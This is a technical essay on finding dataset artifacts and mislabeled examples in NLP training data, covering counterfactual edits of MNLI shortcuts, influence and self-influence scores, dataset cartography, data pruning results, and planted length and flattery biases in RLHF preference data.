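1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without the labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each one as a line of Python that is true or false for any pair.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and the program merges duplicates. This cut 625 candidates to 172.
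3. A statistical test looks for patterns that correlate with a label in 70% of the pairs, correcting for the number of tests. The correlation must recur in the other 30%. The program ranks the survivors and keeps ten.
4. The program checks pairs in which the pattern points to the wrong label. If the trained model chooses that label more often there than on pairs without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the last test.
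5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs so that the pattern disappears but the label stays the same. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer.

If y is the label that the pattern predicts, the effect of editing pair j is

$$\Delta p_j=p(y\mid x_j^{\text{edited}})-p(y\mid x_j)$$

A pattern counts as used if the mean Δp is below −0.03 and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 0.01. Proposing the patterns and writing the edits cost about $10 in API fees.

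In the table, the odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern. The change is the mean Δp for BERT in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change | Edited pairs | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | both |
| Over 50% of words shared | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | both |
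| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | both |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | both |
| "Never", "nothing" etc. in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | both |
| "There", "is" etc. in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
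| "And", "but" etc. in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | neither |

BERT passes the test on nine patterns and RoBERTa on six. Most of BERT's nine are variations on overlap or negation, so they are closer to three separate shortcuts.

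Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses a pattern. That is true, but the row is a poor example because the coverage and precision they report imply that the odds ratio was computed from only about six held-out pairs, five of them contradictions. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2 to 86.

The pattern may also have failed only because so few edits were available. Its mean change of −7.4 points is larger than the change for two patterns that passed. In one BERT run, the mean change was 0.316 standard deviations, which gives

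$$t=0.316\times\sqrt{27}\approx 1.64,\qquad p=0.113$$

With the same mean and spread, about 70 pairs would have been enough to pass. Every pair that fits this pattern also has a negation in the hypothesis, and both models passed the test for negation. The experiment didn't show either model using the combination, but didn't rule it out.

### Why nothing passed on sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on BERT models for the SST-2 and IMDB film reviews, with one training run for each. The pipeline found ten patterns per dataset, all of them lists of opinion words such as "superb" or "stupid", with an average odds ratio of about 5. Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test, and none passed. The average change was −0.3 percentage points on SST-2 and −0.7 on IMDB.

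They had expected this result because such words express the label. A review is negative partly because it calls the film terrible. They say overlap and negation are different because both are logically independent of whether the premise entails the hypothesis. That claim is too strong, since deleting "not" can change the correct label, but it is reasonable not to call "terrible" an artifact.

But the argument doesn't explain why predictions stayed the same. If "terrible" expresses the label, a competent model should use it, and removing it should affect the model's predictions. Eisenstein similarly points out that in "The pizza was amazing", changing the adjective can easily flip the label, while changing the subject usually doesn't.

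The edits are a more likely explanation. They must preserve the label, so "a terrible film" might become "a film I regret paying for", which removes the listed word but keeps the opinion. A model that understands both phrases will give the same answer. An IMDB review also averages 231 words, so plenty of other evidence usually remains. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures influence by removing information from a language model's input and describes the same limitation: information that reinforces an answer the model would give anyway counts as having no influence.

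One of Ravuru and Srivastava's repair experiments suggests that the model uses what these words express. When they used a method called LEACE to erase the directions for the eight IMDB patterns from the model's internal representation, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They explain that this removed sentiment information much more broadly than editing individual words does. So the result of zero out of eight means that the model didn't noticeably depend on those particular words when the opinion stayed the same, not that it ignores opinion words.

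A better test would use "terrible" to describe something other than the film, as in "Terrible storms nearly sink the ship in this wonderful adventure". If replacing "terrible" with "heavy" made the model's prediction noticeably more positive, the model would be reacting to the word regardless of what it describes.

### What else an edit changes

A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the label. Of the 50 MNLI edits, 45 had kept it, but the reviewer checked only five edits per pattern. The failures were borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair.

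If even 10% of the edited contradictions really became neutral, a perfect model would lower its probability of "contradiction" by up to 100 points on those pairs, or up to 10 points on average across all the edited contradictions. That is larger than the 7.9-point drop for negation, although the true effect of borderline cases is probably much smaller.

Both models received the same edited pairs, so if the labels had drifted, RoBERTa's predictions should have moved as well. On the three patterns that only BERT passed, RoBERTa's average change was under 3 points, so label drift probably doesn't explain BERT's results there. This comparison can't rule out label drift for the six patterns that both models passed.

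An edit can also leave part of the cue in place. In one pair about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" in the hypothesis with "cannot" and "unknown". The Python test for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so it classed the edited hypothesis as having no negation. Such errors would make a model seem less reliant on negation than it is.

When several patterns occur in the same text, the pipeline normally removes them together, so Δp is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. This affected one result on a dataset of toxic comments. BERT passed the test for interjections when the edit could remove other patterns too, but not when the edit had to leave them in place (p = 0.068). The pipeline also can't find shortcuts based on topic or style, because every pattern must be a line of code.

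A smaller Δp doesn't prove that the model has been fixed. Retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced groups reduced the average Δp by 62%, but it didn't make the model more robust on the inference benchmarks, and it lowered accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points.

### What influence scores add

Edits can show that a prediction depends on a negation, but not which of the 392,702 training pairs led the model to respond to it, which someone correcting the dataset needs to know. Influence scores can also lead to a cue that is missing from the probe, as they did with the red squares on the sheep photos. Someone editing the probe would have to think of the cue before inserting it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that attributing an output to input features and attributing it to training data give complementary information.

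Editing the input tests the finished model directly and measures the effect as a change in probability. The test doesn't depend on a Hessian, damping or how the model was trained. It also works when the model learned the cue before fine-tuning, which a ranking of the fine-tuning data might not reveal.

When retraining doesn't confirm an influence ranking, it can be hard to tell why. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learn to decline unanswerable questions. They selected the fine-tuning examples with the highest or lowest influence on this behavior, 2.5% of the data at a time, and either deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were inconsistent and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

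They then kept the instructions in the same examples and rewrote the responses, either to decline or to answer. This reliably moved the models in the intended direction, and did so more than rewriting random examples. The ranking had therefore found examples where changing the content matters. But the rewritten responses taught the models something new, so their effect doesn't prove that the original responses had produced the behavior.

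### Following negation from suspicion to confirmation

Edits and influence scores can be used together on one artifact. For negation in MNLI, the first step would be counting how often negation appears with each label. In Ravuru and Srivastava's held-out pairs, 53% of those with a negation in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with one third expected by chance, which is enough to justify testing whether a model uses the pattern.

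The probes should be pairs that contain a negation and that the model wrongly labels as contradictions. For example, the model might output "contradiction" for the premise "The museum is closed on Mondays" and the hypothesis "Visitors can't enter on Mondays", when the correct label is "entailment". Using such pairs also reduces the problem of label drift, because a competent model should give "contradiction" a low probability whether the edited pair is entailed or neutral.

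Each probe needs two edits. One removes the negation ("Visitors are shut out on Mondays"), and the other rewords the hypothesis but keeps the negation ("Guests can't get in on Mondays"). The second edit is a control, because almost any rewording may make a model less confident in a wrong prediction. If the probability of "contradiction" falls from 0.70 to 0.30 with the first edit and to 0.62 with the second, the negation accounts for about 0.32 of the 0.40 fall. People should check the labels, and conclusions should rest on the average over many probes.

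The next step is to find out where the reliance came from. One can compare the normalized influence of training contradictions that contain a negation with that of similar ones that don't, as in the CID, first for the original probe and then for the version without the negation. The difference between the two groups should shrink when the negation is removed from the probe. If it doesn't, the difference probably comes from something else that the negated examples share, such as length.

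Since MNLI has three labels, it may also help to trace why the model preferred "contradiction" to "entailment" in particular. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) makes this kind of comparison for generated text by subtracting one influence score from another. It notes that the subtraction makes little difference with two labels but was critical for text generation, where there are countless alternatives to the right output. With only three labels, the gain on MNLI may be small.

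The last test is retraining. If Ravuru and Srivastava's sample is representative, about 32% of MNLI's contradictions, or roughly 41,000 pairs, have a negation in the hypothesis. Deleting a few hundred of them would probably change little. One could instead rewrite the 5,000 with the highest average influence, removing the negation but keeping the label, and train a new model. One would then train a second model with 5,000 negated contradictions of near-zero influence rewritten instead. Rewriting, unlike deletion, keeps the mix of labels constant.

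The next step is to run the edit test on both models with fresh probes, over several training runs. If reliance on negation falls more in the first model, the influence ranking identified the examples that mattered most. If it falls equally in both, negated contradictions taught the cue, but the influence scores were no better than a simple word search for choosing among them.

Published studies have combined parts of this procedure. *UNMASK* uses counts and then edits. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found influential examples, then masked and reworded inputs, while Jiao and colleagues used attribution scores and then retrained. Sindlinger and colleagues come closest to combining influence, matched inputs and retraining. Removing the sentences that contained words needing a negation, such as "anymore", lowered their largest model's accuracy on matched sentence pairs from 86% to 54%, so the model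 had clearly learned something from those sentences. For facts, accuracy fell by less than 4 points, which left far fewer predictions to trace.

However, they retrained the model before ranking the sentences, so the retraining confirms where the model learned the property but doesn't test whether the highest-ranked sentences mattered more than others of the same kind. Also, a language model is supposed to learn grammar and facts, but not accidental cues in a labeled dataset.

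## What influence scores say about the quality of the labels

A dataset can contain artifacts even if every label is correct, so checking labels is a different task from looking for artifacts. To find wrong labels, researchers often use self-influence, a training example's influence on its own loss. This check may turn up four kinds of example. The table below illustrates them with invented pairs, which use the premise "A woman is selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock" unless the table gives another.

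| Kind | Hypothesis | Label in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | "A person is selling something" | contradiction |
| Rare but correct | "Nobody is on the loading dock" (premise: "Everyone has left the loading dock") | entailment |
| Ambiguous | "A woman is working" | entailment, though some people would choose neutral |
| Correct, with an artifact | "Nobody is on the loading dock" | contradiction |

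Self-influence tends to be high for wrong, rare and ambiguous examples, and low for examples that carry an artifact.

### Why artifacts get low self-influence

In logistic regression, the self-influence of an example z with features x is

$$\mathcal I(z,z)=q^2\,x^\top H^{-1}x$$

where q is the probability the model gives to the label that z doesn't have. The first factor is large when the model finds the label surprising, as it does with most wrong labels and, to a lesser degree, ambiguous ones. The second is large when few other training examples share z's features, because little else then holds those weights in place. An artifact keeps both factors small. The cue makes the label easy to predict, and many other examples contain it.

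Suppose a training set has two labels, "contradiction" and "other", and each text contains exactly one of four patterns. A logistic model with one weight per pattern then learns the share of each label among the texts with that pattern. If m texts share z's pattern, the curvature of the average loss for that weight is (m/n)·q(1 − q), so

$$\frac{\mathcal I(z,z)}{n}=\frac{q^2}{m\,q(1-q)}=\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

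This estimates how much the loss on z would rise if we deleted z and retrained. We can compute the actual rise by recounting the labels.

| Example | Texts with the pattern | Share with the same label | Loss | Self-influence ÷ n | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody", contradiction | 200 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Ordinary text | 200 | 80% | 0.22 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| Ambiguous text | 100 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
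| Rare pattern, right label | 4 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.083 | 0.118 |
| "Nobody", wrongly labeled "other" | 200 | 5% | 3.00 | 0.095 | 0.100 |

The text with the artifact has the lowest score, just over a fifth of the ordinary text's. Self-influence barely separates the wrong label from the rare but correct one, whereas the loss separates them easily. But the loss isn't always better. If the one odd label among the four rare texts is a mistake, its self-influence divided by n is 0.75, the highest in the dataset, while its loss of 1.39 is well below 3.00.

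Ten texts with "nobody" have the label "other". Some of these labels may be wrong, and others may be correct, like the one for the pair about the empty loading dock. All ten texts have the same features in this model, so they get the same score. Deleting them all as suspected errors would make "nobody" a perfect predictor of contradiction and strengthen the artifact. Jung and colleagues used self-influence to find such exceptions so that they could give them more weight.

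Normalizing the gradients helps when tracing a prediction, but it is no use for self-influence, because the cosine between a gradient and itself is 1 for every example.

### How well high scores find wrong labels

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on 4,147 training emails from the Enron1 spam dataset, using logistic regression on word counts. They flipped a random 10% of the labels, then simulated a person who checks the emails in order of self-influence and corrects any flipped label. Over 40 repetitions, the simulated person found the flipped labels sooner this way than by checking at random or starting with the highest training loss. In logistic regression, the advantage over checking by loss has to come from the second factor in the formula, which is larger for emails with unusual combinations of words.

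The advantage doesn't always carry over to neural networks. In a test on a subset of CIFAR-10, *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) reports that someone following the influence-function ranking would have to check 75% of the training images to find 80% of the mislabeled ones. The paper points out that self-influence, whether computed with influence functions or TracIn, essentially measures the size of each example's gradient.

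Random flips are also easy to find, because they are unrelated to the text and the rest of the data contradicts them. In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) compared random errors with real ones in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. They first gave wrong answers to a random 10% of the training questions, then ranked all the training questions by self-influence, using the last layers of the model.

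| Part of the ranking | Share of the wrong answers it contains | Share of its examples that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 29% | about 15% |
| Next 10% | 65% | about 65% |
| Bottom 70% | 6% | about 1% |

The third column follows from the second and the 10% rate. Most of the planted errors ranked just below the top fifth, so a person who started at the top would have read thousands of examples and found few errors. Bejan and colleagues suspect that other kinds of outlier, which disturb the model more, rank highest.

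Real errors, by contrast, were not concentrated at the top. Experts had annotated 205 of the questions, and none of those with a wrong label were in the top 20%. Most of these errors were in the lowest and middle parts of the ranking. The sample is small, and Bejan and colleagues counted debatable answers as correct, but the result does not support the usual practice of looking for annotators' mistakes among the highest-ranked examples.

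One likely reason is that people repeat their mistakes. If annotators misread 190 of 200 similar questions in the same way, each wrong label matches 189 others and gets the same low score as the contradictions with "nobody". Self-influence finds labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the data, so it misses systematic errors for the same reason it misses artifacts.

Newer tests on text still tend to use random errors. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025), for example, flips 20% of the labels in five two-label datasets from the GLUE benchmark and fine-tunes RoBERTa on them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tests a different score, based on swapping labels. On photos with 100 classes, the score's AUC was 0.993 for random errors and 0.912 for human annotators' errors. On a text dataset with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, it averaged only 0.775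 and ranged from 0.743 to 0.841 across five training runs.

Influence between different examples can help with errors that people repeat. Yeh and colleagues trained 20 models on AG News, a dataset of news topics, and kept the training texts that the models got wrong at least 40% of the time. They then defined a distance between two texts a and b that is small when each strongly supports the other's label:

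$$d(a,b)=\max\left(1-\frac{\mathcal I(a,b)}{\sqrt{\mathcal I(a,a)\,\mathcal I(b,b)}},\;0\right)$$

Clustering by this distance gave 31 groups of three or more texts. The paper describes five of these groups, and the texts in each shared a recognizable kind of mistake, so a reviewer can correct a whole group at once. But the method starts from texts that are hard for the models, so it would miss a mistake common enough for the models to have learned it.

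*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) starts from the model's errors instead. It flips 20% of the labels in one class of handwritten digits or chest X-rays, then adds up each training image's influence on all the misclassified test images. Most of the flipped digits were harmful by this measure. The method can only work if the test labels don't share the bias.

### Scores that measure difficulty

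Several scores that researchers use to clean or shrink datasets are called influence scores but don't estimate influence. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) doesn't use that name for its scores, which are based on the probability a model gives to an example's label after each pass through the training data. The mean of these probabilities is the example's *confidence*, and their standard deviation is its *variability*. An example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.97 is easy to learn, one with 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1 is hard to learn, and one that swings between 0.2 and 0.9 is ambiguous to the model, though a person may not find it so.

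Low confidence is a fairly good sign of a bad label. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test of common sense, and trained a simple classifier to recognize the flipped examples from their confidence alone. In the original datasets, it flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of 500,000 SNLI pairs. Two of the researchers then relabeled a sample without seeing the original labels or which examples the classifier had flagged. For SNLI, they judged 76% of the flagged pairs and 4% of the others to be mislabeled or ambiguous.

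If the sample is representative, the classifier found about 11,400 bad pairs and missed about 19,400 (4% of 485,000), for a recall of 37%. This estimate is very rough because the 4% comes from two pairs out of 50. The recall could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 80%.

*Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (Anand, Tan and Minakova, 2023) compares five scores, only one of which estimates influence in the strict sense.

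| Score | What it measures | Influence? |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn self-influence | how much training on the example lowers its own loss | yes |
| Variance of gradients (VoG) | how much the output's sensitivity to the input varies during training | no |
| EL2N | how far the predicted probabilities are from the label | no |
| Forgetting score | how often the model goes from right to wrong on the example | no |
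| PVI | how much information the model can use from the input to predict the label | no |

Influence and difficulty are less distinct in practice than in theory, because self-influence mostly tracks difficulty. In SNLI, the hardest 5% of examples by EL2N and by TracIn had an overlap of 0.37 (0 means no shared examples and 1 means the same set), compared with 0.11 for random sampling.

Anand and colleagues also added random errors to SNLI's labels, up to 30%. The overlap between the examples with the highest TracIn scores and the mislabeled examples was about 0.11, no better than the chance level they report. This is hard to reconcile with the Enron1 result. The results may differ because SNLI already has many pairs that are as hard for a small BERT as mislabeled ones.

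### What pruning did to accuracy

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on a third of each dataset and tested it both on data of the same kind and on NLI Diagnostics, a separate set of inference pairs. The table gives the best accuracy of three runs.

| Training data | SNLI | Diagnostics after SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | Diagnostics after MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0% | 61.8% | 90.2% | 65.0% |
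| Random third | 91.3% | 60.4% | 89.8% | 64.6% |
| Hardest third | 91.8% | 62.0% | 89.5% | 65.3% |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2% | 63.5% | 90.1% | 66.9% |

Removing easy examples barely reduced accuracy on the original datasets and improved it elsewhere. Artifacts in many of the easy examples could explain this, but nobody counted the artifacts in the removed data, and difficult examples may simply be more informative. Training on the hardest third also worked well, although that third should contain a large share of the wrong labels. Deleting every hard example to clean a dataset would therefore discard useful ones.

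Easy examples are useful too. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, the model did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones was enough for it to learn.

Anand and colleagues removed 45% of SNLI, starting with the examples that had the lowest VoG scores, and the accuracy of a smaller BERT fell only from 85.5% to 85.0%. Without tuning, the other scores mostly failed to beat random deletion. TracIn beat it consistently, but only until about 30% of the data had been removed. The team then removed about half of the live user data for a Japanese voice assistant and tested the resulting model on real users for 11 days. Requests that the system couldn't act on fell by 1.2%, but predicted failures on the less common requests rose by 0.6%, possibly because rare but correct examples had been removed.

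Bejan and colleagues removed the examples with the highest self-influence instead.

| Training data | Test data | Removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | same | 10% | 59.1 | 58.5 |
| TriviaQA | same | 2% | 78.1 | 77.5 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | same | 5% | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | Civil Comments | 10% | 95.3 | 95.4 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 5% | 16.1 | 19.0 |
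| Paracrawl (web translations) | news translations | 90% | 21.4 | 30.5 |

The scores are exact matches for questions, accuracy for comments, and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for Paracrawl. The gains are clear only on test data from another source. Bejan and colleagues suggest that when the test set has the same systematic errors as the training set, learning those errors raises a model's score. They report the best result from up to three choices of layers, so differences of half a point mean little.

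Keeping all the data and adjusting how often each part was sampled worked better than filtering at a fixed cut-off. An algorithm learned during training how often to draw from each of several bands of data, grouped by self-influence. This raised the score on Natural Questions to 59.7, above the scores for both the full and the filtered data. On the toxicity data, with a different model, accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.6%.

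### When the people who label prefer long answers

If raters favor long or flattering answers regardless of quality, length or flattery becomes an artifact in the human choices used to train reward models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work, a less stable source of bias, could carry over into the reward model.

Min and colleagues' earlier experiment, which reversed labels in favor of long answers, used 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. For a second training set of the same size, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how flattering each answer was, then reversed 4.17% of the labels to favor the more flattering answer. The probes for this set were 171 comparisons in which people had preferred the less flattering answer. The reward model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

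The table gives each score's AUC and the share of unaltered comparisons that it wrongly flags when it finds 80% of the reversed ones.

| Score | Length: AUC | Length: false alarms | Flattery: AUC | Flattery: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the probes | 0.800 | 34% | 0.711 | 51% |
| Low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 64% | 0.585 | 70% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 67% | 0.533 | 72% |
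| Distance to the nearest probes | 0.582 | 70% | 0.533 | 77% |
| Mahalanobis distance to the probes | 0.576 | 72% | 0.560 | 76% |

Low confidence ranks examples in the same order as the training loss, so this is also a comparison with a loss baseline. The loss does poorly here, as it does on artifacts, because the model has learned to favor long answers and the reversed labels no longer produce a high loss. Influence does better because the probes come from data without the planted bias.

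Even so, the precision is low. To find 787 of the 984 reversed labels in the length experiment using influence scores, a reviewer would have to read about 5,500 comparisons, of which one in seven would be a planted error. Ranking by confidence would mean reading about 9,700. In the flattery experiment, one in sixteen of the comparisons read using influence scores would be a planted error. Of the baselines, prompting GPT-4o to pick the more helpful answer came closest to influence on length. At the same rate of false alarms, influence found 5.3% more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o for length and 14.8% more for flattery.

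Min and colleagues also ranked the original labels. In the flattery data, human judges rejected 55 of the 100 labels ranked most harmful and 33 of 100 random ones. This gap is smaller than the one for length.

The retraining results look weaker when both parts of the validation data are considered. Reversing the most harmful 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy from 49.9% to 64.1% where people had preferred the shorter answer, but lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% where they had preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy, weighted by the size of each part, rose from 47% to 49%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that picked the shorter answer 64% of the time without reading either answer would do almost as well. The repair seems to have replaced some of the preference for long answers with a preference for short ones. The flattery result is more convincing because overall accuracy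 rose from 64% to 70%, though on only 321 comparisons.

Comparisons labeled by an expert can also show annotators how to change their approach. Min and colleagues simulated an expert and five novices who gave different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The novices favored verbose answers, while the expert marked them down. Adjusting the novices' weights according to influence on 432 expert comparisons raised their agreement with the expert by 15.8%, while two distance-based methods lowered it. Real novices can't adjust their judgment as precisely as the simulation adjusted these weights.

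*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) tested gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, against an approximation that includes it. On one small dataset, gradient similarity was better at finding helpful comparisons but possibly worse at finding harmful ones, which a label check is meant to find.

### Why no score belongs to the dataset alone

Min and colleagues kept the training data and reward model from the length experiment but replaced the probes, in which people had preferred the shorter answer, with ones in which they had preferred the longer answer. The AUC for the reversed labels fell from 0.800 to 0.202. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the ranking had flipped, so the reversed labels now ranked among the most helpful examples.

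The four-pattern model shows how this happens. Take one of the ten texts with "nobody" and the label "other", and measure its influence on new texts with "nobody", using their correct labels. Divided by n, its score is +0.095 for a probe labeled "other" and −0.005 for one labeled "contradiction". Its average score depends on the mix of probes:

| Share of "nobody" probes labeled "other" | Average score ÷ n | The text appears to be |
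|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.005 | harmful |
| 5% | 0 | neither |
| 50% | +0.045 | helpful |

The average influence is zero at 5% because that is also the share in the training set. When the training loss is at a minimum, the average gradient over the training data is zero, so if the probes have the same mix of examples as the training data, every training example has an average influence of zero. An ordinary validation set, collected in the same way as the training data, has nearly the same mix. Averaging signed scores over such a set therefore can't expose an artifact that both sets share.

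Scores also change with the model. Bejan and colleagues calculated self-influence on Natural Questions for pairs of models and compared the top 10% of each ranking. Two random lists of that size would share about 10% of their examples. The ranges cover different choices of layers.

| Difference between the two models | Shared examples in the top 10% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, data order and starting parameters | 78–88% | 0.78–0.93 |
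| 220 or 770 million parameters | 42–68% | 0.43–0.63 |
| Type of attention | 42–61% | 0.29–0.59 |

Self-influence scores are fairly stable when the same model is retrained. They are much more stable than scores for influence between different examples, for which Bejan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a maximum overlap of 33%. But a different model can produce a substantially different list of suspect examples. Scores from the last layers were the most stable across training runs and the least stable across models, so repeating a run is a poor guide to whether another model would give similar scores.

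The choice of standardization can matter as much. Anand and colleagues standardized VoG scores either within each class or over the whole dataset. On SNLI, standardizing within classes gave slightly better accuracy after pruning. On the voice assistant, with 52% of the data removed, errors in recognizing a request's domain rose by 5.5% when scores were standardized within classes and by 2.9% when they were standardized over the whole dataset. VoG isn't an influence score, but the same choice arises for any ranking that mixes classes. Standardized influence scores also average zero, so some will be negative however good the labels are, and a figure such as "40% of the examples are harmful" would not be evidence about the dataset.

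A figure for a whole dataset would therefore have to come with the model and the layers used, the number of training runs and how much they differed, the source of the probes and who labeled them, and the formula and standardization. It would also need people to check samples from both ends of the ranking. The SNLI check by Swayamdipta and colleagues has most of what such an estimate needs. Their classifier flagged 3% of the pairs, of which 76% were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the rest, so the overall rate is

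$$0.03\times 0.76+0.97\times 0.04\approx 0.06$$

or about 6%. Most of that comes from the pairs that the classifier did not flag. With only 50 of those checked, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%, and the cheapest way to narrow the range would be to have people read more of them.
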